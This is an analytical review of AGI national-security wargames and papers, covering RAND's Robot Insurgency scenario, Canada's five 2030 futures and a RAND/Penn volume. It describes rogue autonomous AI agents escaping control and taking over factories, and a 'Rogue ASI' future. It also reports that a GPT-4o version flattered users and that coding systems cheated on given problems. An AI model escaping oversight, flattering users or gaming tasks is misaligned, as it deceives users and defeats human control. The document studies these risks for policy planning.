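Predd and colleagues found that players' views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took measures that might help American AI development but could undermine stability between the United States and China. Players who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes.

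Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a measure lowers the chance of China reaching AGI first by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of war by 2 points. Someone who is certain that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the other thinks the measure cuts the risk of Chinese domination by 20 points. Someone who puts the odds of such domination at 5 percent thinks it cuts that risk by only 1 point (5 percent of 20), while still adding 2 points to the risk of war. This difference in belief could lead them to give the president opposite advice, even if they agree about the intelligence and dread war equally.

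Players also ranked the dangers differently. Some worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Others, more concerned about safety, were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, an informal understanding, with China.

These two disagreements are separate, so a player could believe both that AGI gives its first owner a huge advantage and that a rushed AGI might escape human control. That player has the hardest choice, because if AGI is that powerful, losing the race and winning it carelessly both look terrible.

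Players' advice to the president also depended on how much time they thought they had, which Predd and colleagues trace to differing definitions of AGI. Organizers have never agreed on a definition. If AGI means a system about as good as a human expert, officials may have months to test and debate it, but if it means a system that can rapidly improve itself, waiting for the next scheduled meeting could be a mistake.

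#### What came from the script

The designers gave players a Chinese program with a budget and a deadline, and an American company asking for support. They left players to judge whether the claims were true and whether being first would matter. The split over first-mover advantage therefore reflects the players' own judgment, and it is the most useful result of the exercise.

The prominence of racing in the discussion is weaker evidence, because players who are first told of a rival's crash program and then asked for help will naturally spend time on how to speed things up. If turn two had begun with a company reporting that its new system had deceived its testers, the same players might have spent far more time discussing safety.

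Predd and colleagues describe judgments about first-mover advantage as motivating players' recommendations, but players' policy preferences could also have shaped those judgments. Someone who already favored a hard line toward China before the exercise may find the case for a lasting advantage persuasive because it supports that line. To distinguish the two explanations, RAND could ask players about first-mover advantage before the briefing, or tell half the groups that the advantage would last six months and the other half ten years.

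### Cyber Surprise

Cyber Surprise removes the uncertainty about who is ahead. China has fielded a better AI for cyber operations than its rivals have, and the Americans must respond. Of the scenarios in the table, it comes closest to a software-only advantage, because China's lead comes from a model rather than new ships or missiles. It also resembles Mitre's wonder weapon.

The six runs assume China's superiority, so they can only show what officials would do if they believed in it. Those decisions would also depend heavily on what "superior" means, since the word could describe a model that finds twice as many software flaws as its rivals or one that can shut down an air force.

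In July 2026, members of Congress and their staff played through a U.S.–China crisis in which AI had a much smaller role. Defense One (2026) reported that, in the scenario, cyberattacks hit networks supporting U.S. forces and supplies. Players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private companies that run critical infrastructure, and whether moving U.S. forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. AI appeared in a misinformation campaign and in a few of the attacks, which used stolen credentials or interfered with logistics and routing. Representative Michael McCaul told the players that cyber operations would always lead in a shooting war.

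AI was one tool among several in the congressional game, while in Cyber Surprise it is the reason for the crisis. The organizers therefore built nearly opposite assumptions about how much AI changes cyber warfare into the two games before play began, and neither group of players could test the assumption it was given.

In the congressional game, some of the simulated attacks disrupted networks at once, but others seemed designed to preserve access that the attacker could use later. A country that led in cyber AI for only a few months could use that time to plant hidden access in its rival's networks. It might still benefit from that access after the rival had caught up, unless the rival found the intruders or replaced the systems they were hiding in.

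#### The objection to "day after" scripts

In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that stories like these have misled cyber policy for thirty years. He was responding to a report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophic cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. In the familiar script, he says, catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington will act only after the attack, unless fear of the scenario moves it to act sooner. He adds that news media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and people take the concern of serious figures as a reason to worry.

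Lawson is criticizing the companies' planning, not RAND's series, but parts of his criticism also apply to RAND. Smith and colleagues expect AI policy to come mostly out of crises, and players in two of the four Robot Insurgency runs worried about public panic. His criticism about inevitability applies less, since Girven presents the exercises as preparation and Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical. The danger Lawson describes arises mainly afterwards, when readers remember that former deputy secretaries spent two hours on a rogue AI but forget that they did so at RAND's request.

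### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack by unknown attackers on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In turn two, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

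#### Different culprits, opposite responses

Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs tried to work out who was responsible, because their advice depended on it.

| Suspected attacker | What players thought it would require |
|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war, with an assertive response meant to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
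| Terrorists | A broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

Players thought the United States could not mobilize against China around Taiwan and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming pushed players toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

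The order of events makes this worse, because a government that blamed China in the first week and mobilized would discover in the second that it needed China's help, after giving China reason to prepare for war. Some players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, and suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

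The need for attribution was partly built into the exercise. The designers withheld the attacker's identity and listed how to respond to that uncertainty among the decisions for turn one, so any group would have discussed it. The players themselves showed that the plausible answers about who attacked led to incompatible policies toward China, and they identified those policies.

The same caution applies to the gloomiest conclusion many players reached, that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues link this to how far the agents had spread in the scenario, which the designers had decided. The designers also chose to emphasize loss of control because people often describe its potential harm as very large while acknowledging that how it might happen is unclear.

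#### What the players asked for

In every run, players wanted to shut down infected machines but questioned whether the government could. It would need to know which systems were in use and which were most exposed, and it would need cooperation from the companies that make and run them, some of which are foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. Two groups considered doing this in advance and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

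They also wanted the government to be able to analyze an AI model quickly, to learn what it could do and whether its attack was accidental or deliberate. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. Their ideas for striking back at the agents ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They asked for backups for finance, food and health care systems, and for ways to deter other states from exploiting the emergency. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI to be in place before the crisis began.

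Loss of control did not lead everyone to favor slowing AI down. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI-enabled defenses, and they wanted plans to develop and deploy them quickly, during the crisis. A frightening accident could therefore speed up military adoption rather than bring about restraint.

Repeating the scenario brought out points that a single session would probably have missed. Players in all four runs recommended large-scale coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but only one run included a warning that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination. Players in two runs discussed what civilians should do, and disagreed. Some thought the public might have to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment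 needed for the recovery and escalate the damage.

#### Who the players were

RAND classified only 7 of the 50 participants as current or former government principals. Another 10 were current or former government staff, and the remaining 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior.

The players' experience varied widely between runs. The third run had no principals, and nine of its 12 players were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former government principals or staff. Yet both groups worried about further attacks, tried to identify the attacker and saw a need to cooperate with China. The groups may have agreed because these responses are sensible, or because the script leads almost anyone to them.

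Smith and colleagues propose future runs in which players might be able to attribute the attack rapidly, or the country might already have invested in protecting its infrastructure. RAND could then compare groups that have a capability with groups that don't. That would be better evidence of the capability's value than a list of what players want, although the designers would still decide how well the capability worked.

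### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, drawn from senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, a virus generated with AI escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic, while several states and nonstate groups race to acquire biological weapons made the same way.

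Players disagreed about whether AI was a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, which roughly means whether it helps people who could already make such weapons work faster and better, or creates a new kind of danger. The answer affects whom a government should watch. The list of suspects stays fairly short if AI mainly helps existing programs, but a government can't list every suspect if AI also lets untrained people make weapons, which is Mitre's third problem.

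This bears on the choice Shenk and colleagues identify between restricting AI models and focusing on specific threat actors. Restrictions could stop people unknown to any intelligence agency, but they hinder legitimate researchers and companies, and they fail once a capable model is available without restrictions. Targeting particular actors does not hinder science, but the government has to find them in time. Players also had to consider when to escalate and what would deter an opponent.

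ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short digest of the RAND report, makes stronger claims than RAND's own takeaways. According to the digest, the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible and that both restrictions and action against malicious actors are necessary. Shenk and colleagues list the choice between the two as one of the issues on which players' advice depended. Their version is safer to rely on because it claims less.

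Players would have had good reason to doubt containment in either case, because it has already failed in this scenario. The virus is loose and several actors are trying to get the technology. Players whose scenario began a year earlier, when one laboratory held the only dangerous model, might have viewed restrictions much more favorably.

The players' highest-priority request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for monitoring of proliferation and for stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Biological surveillance that detects an unusual outbreak early helps whether the virus came from a state, a terrorist group, a laboratory accident or nature. Robot Insurgency players similarly favored some steps regardless of who had attacked.

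Slow adoption may do less to prolong a lead when the threat is biological weapons. Having to rewrite doctrine and retrain can slow a rival's armed forces, but a small group making a pathogen doesn't have to do either. It still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If AI reduced those needs, the group could use the capability much sooner after obtaining it than a fleet or air force could, and the first developer would get less protection from being first.

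### The economic and civil-society games

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest group of published runs, which is also the group least related to war. It brings together 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. One scenario is called Economic Crisis and the other Business and Civil Society.

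In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. The main conclusion is that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. Severe disruption was a premise of the games, so they aren't evidence that it will happen. But players gave reasons to doubt that programs designed for ordinary unemployment would cope with it, and they were a more varied group than the players in Robot Insurgency, who were mostly officials and analysts.

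The connection with military power is indirect. Many Two Moonshots players wanted to put capital into AI companies and loosen energy rules, but their scenario, as Predd and colleagues describe it, included no unemployment crisis. Players in the economic and civil-society games faced a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. A government in that position would have to find money and public support for an AI race with China while AI was putting voters out of work.

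## A Canadian government exercise and a Federation of American Scientists roundtable

RAND's players acted as advisers to an American president, but officials and legislators at two other meetings in 2025 discussed AGI without playing roles. In March, Canadian security and intelligence officials spent a day in Ottawa with AI researchers and industry representatives, considering how AI might develop by 2030. In September, two members of Congress attended a roundtable on AGI in the U.S. Capitol.

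### Five futures for 2030

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted the Ottawa workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios by combining three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five rates), whether people can control it (two levels), and how many developers are at the frontier (three levels). From the 30 possible combinations, they picked five, favoring extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them.

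| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Who has it | Effect on military power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than in 2026, but more reliable | Many companies in many countries | AI powers pull further ahead of other countries, but not of each other |
| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many tasks but falls short of AGI | Many companies and countries, which adopt it at different rates | Sudden advances, such as in finding mobile nuclear missiles, could undermine deterrence |
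| Hypercompetition | ASI that people can control | Two or more companies or states | Catastrophic war becomes more likely, though a stable standoff is possible |
| Hyperpower | ASI that people can control | One company or state | The owner can dominate everyone else |
| Rogue ASI | ASI that nobody can control | No one | Humanity could lose power to the AI or die out |

In the two slower scenarios, countries differ mainly in how well they use AI. Once someone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), it matters much more how many developers have the most advanced systems. One developer could gain a large lead by automating AI research first, making decades of progress in a few months and then using its AI to sabotage competitors. Theft, open-source models and easy access to chips would help competitors keep up. In the Hypercompetition scenario, several developers reach ASI at about the same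 time, partly because hackers have stolen the key designs.

In Hyperpower, Cass-Beggs and da Mota assume a decisive advantage by stipulating that anyone who controls an ASI has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. Some participants objected that supply chains, energy and costs would still limit what the system could do.

None of the five scenarios has AI staying at the level of AGI, because the organizers expect that stage to be brief. Once one system matches a human expert, its owner can run many fast copies of it, and the organizers think ASI would follow almost at once. If ASI took five years instead, militaries would spend those years adopting human-level AI, a period the scenarios don't cover.

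Precarious Precipice may underestimate how fast AI is improving at coding. In its scenario, AI agents in 2030 can complete coding tasks that take a human expert several hours or days. The Federation of American Scientists' background paper for the Capitol roundtable reported that the best systems in 2025 could already complete, half the time, software tasks that take people over two hours, and that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every seven months. If the trend continued, AI might handle month-long software tasks by 2030.

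### Preparing for ASI within five years

According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota, the Ottawa workshop's overarching finding was that governments should start preparing now for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or ASI within five years. The date came from the organizers, who had set every scenario in 2030, rather than from the participants.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan, so the recommendation doesn't depend on ASI by 2030 being likely. A 5 percent chance over five years is about 1 percent a year, the same odds as a hundred-year flood, which governments plan for.

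This is a good argument for having a plan, but not for any particular plan. The organizers divide their proposals into "no regrets" steps that would help in most futures, such as stronger cyber defenses, and "necessary bets" that matter mainly in one, such as an agreement that could enforce a moratorium on ASI. Governments would normally carry out the first kind and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to start on both as soon as possible, and consider the cost relatively modest.

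However, some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall, they recommend removing regulations to speed up adoption, but for Precarious Precipice, they recommend international limits on adoption if AI starts to displace people from decision-making. A government can't fully pursue both, and to choose between them it would need some idea of how likely each future is.

### Adopting too slowly, or too much

Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that countries that adopt AI too slowly could decline militarily as well as economically, because their intelligence and defense systems would fall behind their rivals' and a weaker economy would leave less money for defense. Participants discussing AI Stall also listed slow or uneven adoption as a risk. One said adoption would "entirely change the national security landscape" even if the technology barely improved.

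In that scenario, the gap between AI powers and everyone else grows, while the balance between the superpowers hardly changes. Slow adoption is therefore a bigger threat to a country trying to keep up than to the two superpowers. The organizers are inconsistent about whether cheap autonomous weapons would help smaller countries. They list such weapons as an opportunity for "lesser powers", but in their narrative of the same scenario the weapons generally favor the richest and most advanced states.

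Adopting too much AI has its own dangers. Unreliable systems could fail together in unexpected ways, and people could lose the skills they would need to take over and might eventually stop making the important decisions. The military that adopts AI fastest may not be the strongest if its forces can't operate when the AI fails. But a country that held back for these reasons would risk falling behind rivals that did not. Its rivals would face the same pressure, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could keep to a sensible level of adoption unless the others agreed to similar limits.

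In August 2026, Da Mota described the same dilemma in the Network for Strategic Analysis' *Policy Forum*, a Canadian collection of short expert opinions. He argued that nobody yet understands how AI will change the battlefield, so Canada can't judge how heavily to rely on it. Relying on it too much could erode soldiers' skills and make it unclear who is accountable for a decision, while relying on it too little would give rivals an advantage.

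### What worries a middle power

The Canadian participants had to think about living with someone else's ASI, while Americans in RAND's exercises argued about whether to race China. The Canadians worried about getting caught between rival blocs, foreign interference through private AI companies, and countries with ASI annexing territory. Cass-Beggs and da Mota name only Taiwan as a country participants thought might be annexed. At the time, President Trump was publicly calling for Canada to become the 51st U.S. state.

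Participants who considered a future in which only China had ASI identified no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Several were less worried about American ASI because the United States was an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that alliance, some suggested hoping "to be on their good side".

Several of those who considered an American monopoly on ASI thought the main risk was nuclear war, because a rival might strike before the gap in power became too wide. They added that the mere belief that someone was about to get ASI could start a conflict. Good relations with the United States would not protect Canada from such a war.

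Canada has little direct influence over any of this. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading powers won't cooperate, other governments should lay the groundwork for agreements those powers could join later. In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest actors controlled ASI, which is an argument for sharing control. Yet the recommendations also call for limits on the spread of AI that could help attackers build weapons. A group of governments could do both by jointly controlling the most powerful systems and keeping them from everyone else, but a middle power could not count on a place in the group.

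Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, also writing for the Network for Strategic Analysis, argues that Canada needs to plan for AGI even though it won't build it, because a country in that position has every reason to influence the rules while it still can. More than thirty Canadian members of parliament and senators have called superintelligence a national security priority. But the AI strategy that Canada published in June 2026, 15 months after its government co-hosted the workshop, does not address security or military matters.

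### The Capitol roundtable

The Federation of American Scientists held the roundtable with the Future of Life Institute. The federation's event page, *AGI and Global Risks Convening*, lists discussions of what AGI is, what the U.S. government might do about it and how it could affect competition with China. The mistaken note about AI and biology at the front of the readout appears word for word in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which covers a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington that June. Somebody probably copied it from one report to the other by mistake.

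The participants included Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The readout does not attribute any remarks to Foster or Lieu, so it does not show whether they agreed with its findings. Before the meeting, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists wrote background papers for the participants, one of which summarized RAND's five hard problems.

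#### What participants agreed on

Participants broadly agreed that AI becomes more dangerous as it reasons better, acts more independently and contributes more to research and planning. They agreed on this even though "AGI" is a contested term and nobody knows when it will arrive. Many saw the uncertainty as a reason to plan early, since the dangers could appear quickly once AI systems became more autonomous.

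On military power, participants thought early adopters might build up advantages in research, decision-making and operations. They also worried that governments would become more sensitive to apparent gaps with their rivals and misjudge those gaps. The Federation of American Scientists does not report any estimate of how large these advantages would be or how long they would last.

Panelists doubted that the United States and China were in the same race. China's "AI Plus" strategy aims for 90 percent adoption across the economy by 2030, and AGI seemed to matter less in Beijing than in Silicon Valley. The panelists suggested that "good enough" AI, deployed cheaply and widely, might be more important than having the best model. RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, by contrast, includes a Chinese crash program. However, the panelists relied on public information, which would not reveal a secret program.

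They also distinguished two ways AI could lead to conflict. Governments might fight over AI itself, for instance by taking drastic steps to hold back a rival's progress. Or their use of AI in cyber operations or military decision-making might accidentally start a conflict that neither side wanted.

#### Where they objected

Participants objected most clearly to a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a U.S. congressional commission had recommended in 2024. The original project was secret, centralized and government-run, while AI research is largely open, global and private. Participants argued that a government-led effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire.

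It's harder to tell how many people doubted AGI itself. The Federation of American Scientists mentions skeptics who expect it in 10 to 20 years, and others who consider the idea too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' sustained attention now. But its source for the first view is a social media post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, and it doesn't make clear whether anyone at the roundtable held either view. People who think AGI is too distant to matter are probably also less likely to attend a day-long discussion of it.

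#### The policy options

The Federation of American Scientists offers six options for the U.S. government:

1. Define advanced AI by what it can do, and choose signposts that would show when it is becoming more dangerous.
2. Build the government's own ability to test AI systems, and set safety standards for high-risk uses.
3. Plan and run wargames for misuse, loss of control, rapid spread and escalation.
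4. Set up trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and emerging risks.
5. Create a coordination hub, modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence and planning across agencies.
6. Work more closely with allies, especially those that supply chips and other hardware, and consult them before major actions that affect supply chains.

Participants don't necessarily endorse any of these. The readout records no objections, but there was apparently no vote, so this doesn't show that everyone agreed.

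### Two ways of handling doubt about AGI

The Ottawa organizers asked participants to set aside how likely each scenario was and think about what they would do if it happened. This lets people who doubt that ASI is coming help plan for it. But officials can't use the scenarios alone to work out which one they are in.

At the Capitol, participants wanted to replace the single threshold of AGI with several more practical ones, such as whether AI can automate much of research and development, work independently for long periods or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. If a model designed drones better than any team of engineers but couldn't manage an office calendar, a defense ministry would need to respond while experts could still be arguing about whether it was AGI. However, officials would have several boundaries to argue about instead of one, including how much of research and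 development AI must be able to automate.

Officials in Ottawa would eventually need thresholds too. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that nobody build AGI, "appropriately defined", until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. No one could enforce that rule without a definition of AGI. In the closing session, participants asked for measurable milestones, with responses planned in advance. The Capitol signposts could serve as those milestones by showing officials which Ottawa scenario was becoming more likely.

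*Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists' report on its full series of roundtables, returns to planning for several futures. It describes three views of AI: a "mirage" that won't live up to the hype, a "normal technology" that spreads gradually like electricity, and an "autonomous power" that may escape human control. People with different views could still support better testing, more openness from developers and more technical expertise in government. For any other proposal, the report suggests asking what evidence would count against it and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course.

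Most of the analysis in *Converging Risks* uses only the second and third views, because the Federation of American Scientists considers them more useful for studying global risks. Military planners also have a reason to consider the first view, because if AI turned out to be a mirage, a military that had cut personnel and reorganized around it could end up weaker than one that had waited.

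## The University of Pennsylvania and RAND papers on an AGI race

In 2025, RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's center for global affairs, commissioned papers on how a race to AGI, especially one between the United States and China, would affect international security. The volume, by Kreps and colleagues, came out on September 24 with five papers by six specialists in AI, international relations and national security. Perry World House then held a conference on AI and international politics on October 6 and 7, and in November it published a report on the discussions along with eleven short signed essays.

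The volume's editors included Mitre and Predd, who had written RAND's list of five hard problems, and Michael Horowitz, the director of Perry World House. The editors didn't tell the authors how to define AGI, a race or stability, so the papers differ in their forecasts as well as their recommendations. The table covers four of the five papers. The fifth, by Karl Mueller, is about deterring attacks on AGI projects.

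| Author | What counts as AGI | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across many fields | In 15 to 30 years |
| Brundage | A "digital-only" version: computers do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| Fearon | Anything from today's models to superintelligence | His argument doesn't depend on the date |
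| Vaynman and Volpe | Highly autonomous AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work | In 5 to 10 years |

The editors single out two disputes: whether the uncertain years before AGI or the race to build it is more dangerous, and whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive weapons available to more actors.

### Kreps on the years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that reaching AGI quickly and openly would be safer than approaching it slowly in secret. She starts from the security dilemma in international relations, in which one country's efforts to protect itself can look like preparation for an attack, so its rival arms too. AI makes this worse because outsiders can't see progress in code, datasets and private computing clusters as easily as they can count missiles. A government that can't tell how far a rival has got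 will assume the worst, and may decide to strike before it falls further behind. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances there are for a disastrous mistake.

Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, mainly as a forecasting tool that could estimate, for instance, the economic damage from sanctions or the risk that a conflict would escalate through proxies. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but use shared formats and stress tests, so that rivals would enter a crisis with similar expectations about where it might lead.

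This argument assumes that governments and leading companies can see a fair amount of each other's progress, through published test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs. Kreps admits that a country that shares information while its rival keeps secrets could end up worse off, and that China might see secrecy as a first-mover advantage. She also compares a fast, open race only with a slow, opaque one. Slow, open development would also reduce uncertainty, and it would leave more time to find faults in the technology.

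Kreps's main historical example fits her case poorly. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as products of deep uncertainty, but all of them came after the atomic bomb. Washington knew about the technology and still did not know what Moscow would do with it. Kreps could reply that AGI, unlike a bomb, helps people predict. Her argument would then depend on governments trusting the predictions, and she acknowledges that a model's errors could build up through a chain of decisions and cause the escalation she wants to prevent.

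### Brundage on the race itself

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the speed of the race is the problem. Building AI safely takes care, but companies and countries benefit from being first, so he expects them to cut corners on safety.

Brundage offers evidence that companies already do. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that the company may relax its safeguards if competitors do. Outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing procedures could explain some of the change, but he argues that companies would then be fixing more known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems from several companies cheated on the problems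 people gave them.

He describes four kinds of crisis that competition makes more likely:

- A "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can step in, as happened in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.
- A preemptive war, in which a state attacks because it believes its rival is about to build AI that could, for example, neutralize its nuclear weapons.
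- A catastrophic biological or cyber attack by a terrorist group or another state, using AI in place of expertise it lacks.
- Loss of control over a frontier AI system.

Brundage says his argument doesn't depend on the concept of AGI, but it does depend on how fast AI improves. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and habits of talking to each other, while AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. If AI improves more slowly than he expects, governments will have more time to make similar arrangements. His evidence also comes from companies, and armed forces buy technology far more cautiously. He grants that procurement rules and a strong preference for human control may slow armed forces down, but he expects competition to weaken this caution. A rushed chatbot release is only weak evidence for that forecast.

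Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect the ambiguous period to end at different times. On Brundage's dates, it had little more than two years left when the volume appeared, so hurrying would shorten it by months at best. On Kreps's dates, it could last until 2055, and hurrying might save a decade or more. The editors think whether hurrying helps also depends on whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. Brundage's examples suggest that this pressure shortens testing, but the same companies still publish accounts of what their testers did, so the examples don't show that racing has ended the kind of openness Kreps relies on.

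### Fearon on the nuclear balance

James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, challenges the claim that AGI could be as revolutionary as nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons changed international politics by letting a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, and he argues that AGI won't undo that change. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers, he says, war is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

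To change this, AGI would have to do one of two things for its owner.

The first is to make possible a strike that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, getting thousands of steps right without a rehearsal. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, it destroys all of them only about 13 percent of the time (0.99^200). Even at 99.9 percent per target, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one weapon survives. The defender can make this harder by using decoys or by moving weapons at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

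This arithmetic might not apply to a cyberattack, which could disable many weapons at once through their shared command system. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

Fearon thinks the other possibility, a near-perfect defense, is even harder to achieve, because an opponent can add missiles that change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys, or stop using missiles altogether. He asks why a government couldn't get small nuclear devices into a country if smugglers can get huge quantities of drugs in.

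Fearon means his argument to apply to superintelligence as well as AGI, but he assumes that even a superintelligence would be limited by physics, missing information and the impossibility of testing a nuclear war in advance. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he isn't sure that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems anyone faced.

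Fearon argues convincingly that a sane government would not attempt a disarming strike. But some of the countermeasures are frightening, such as hiding warheads in a rival's territory and programming missiles so that nobody can contact them after launch. States would also need time to put them in place. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers, so AGI could make nuclear war more likely even if it does not upset the nuclear balance.

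Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, looks at that risk more closely, but for specific uses of AI rather than AGI. He argues that states are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways the more confident they are that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state without that confidence has more reason to let machines speed up its warnings or its response. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An AI warning system would have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones, and an officer who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm as Petrov did. Horowitz expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to overrate a new technology early on and may later underrate it once it has become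 reliable.

#### Who is on the other side

No other author in the volume argues that AGI would overturn the nuclear balance. Most of Fearon's opponents are outside the volume. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, one of the November essays, names three of them: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could lead to a disarming preventive strike. She contrasts them with Edward Geist of RAND, who expects AI to help with deception and so make weapons harder to find. Lonergan doesn't choose between the two views, because "military AI" covers many tools and "deterrence" many situations.

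Fearon also disagrees with his editors Mitre and Predd about the first two hard problems on their list, wonder weapons and systemic shifts in power. He considers both too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or a preemptive attack. Brundage and Mueller give the most serious reply in the volume. They argue that a government might attack because it *believes* its rival is about to escape retaliation, even if Fearon is right that the rival can't.

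Fearon worries more about the third problem on the list, nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly, infectious pathogen, he considers it obvious that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. States at least have to fear retaliation and infecting their own populations. He also expects AGI to help small groups spread propaganda that destroys people's trust in one another, making it harder for governments to deal with everything else. Brundage, whose timetable is much shorter than most, shares the concern about weapons. He points out that a terrorist would need only a model good enough for the job, not the best in the world.

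### Why arms control fits AGI poorly

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, say that AI is in a "dead zone" where inspection can't work. They assess a technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely a country's economy and armed forces use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating, and if the technology is also widespread, this reveals far more than the agreement requires.

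Nuclear power avoids the second difficulty because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But to check what a large AI model is for, an inspector might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the armed forces use it, and could learn both a company's trade secrets and the military's weaknesses. Few governments would allow that, even if every side would be better off with limits.

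The historical record gives some support. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, another November essay, Dumbacher (2025) points out that arms control has relied on things other countries can see, such as tests and numbers of weapons. States have signed binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but have agreed only to voluntary measures on cyberattacks and to nothing on automation. Dumbacher concludes that information technologies get informal arrangements at best. This goes slightly too far, since the international rules on radio frequencies are binding, though they mainly prevent interference and don't limit anybody's forces.

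The editors write that their contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit. Brundage may be an exception, because he wants a verification system modeled on the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites. Vaynman and Volpe call the idea of a nuclear-style agency "fundamentally flawed" for the large models on which other AI systems are built.

Brundage proposes that inspectors start with compute. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, large data centers are hard to hide, and a chip can do only so many calculations per second. Inspectors who know roughly how many chips a country has could therefore ask it to account for their use. They would try to keep the unexplained part, which he calls "dark compute", acceptably small. He thinks this could work for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones.

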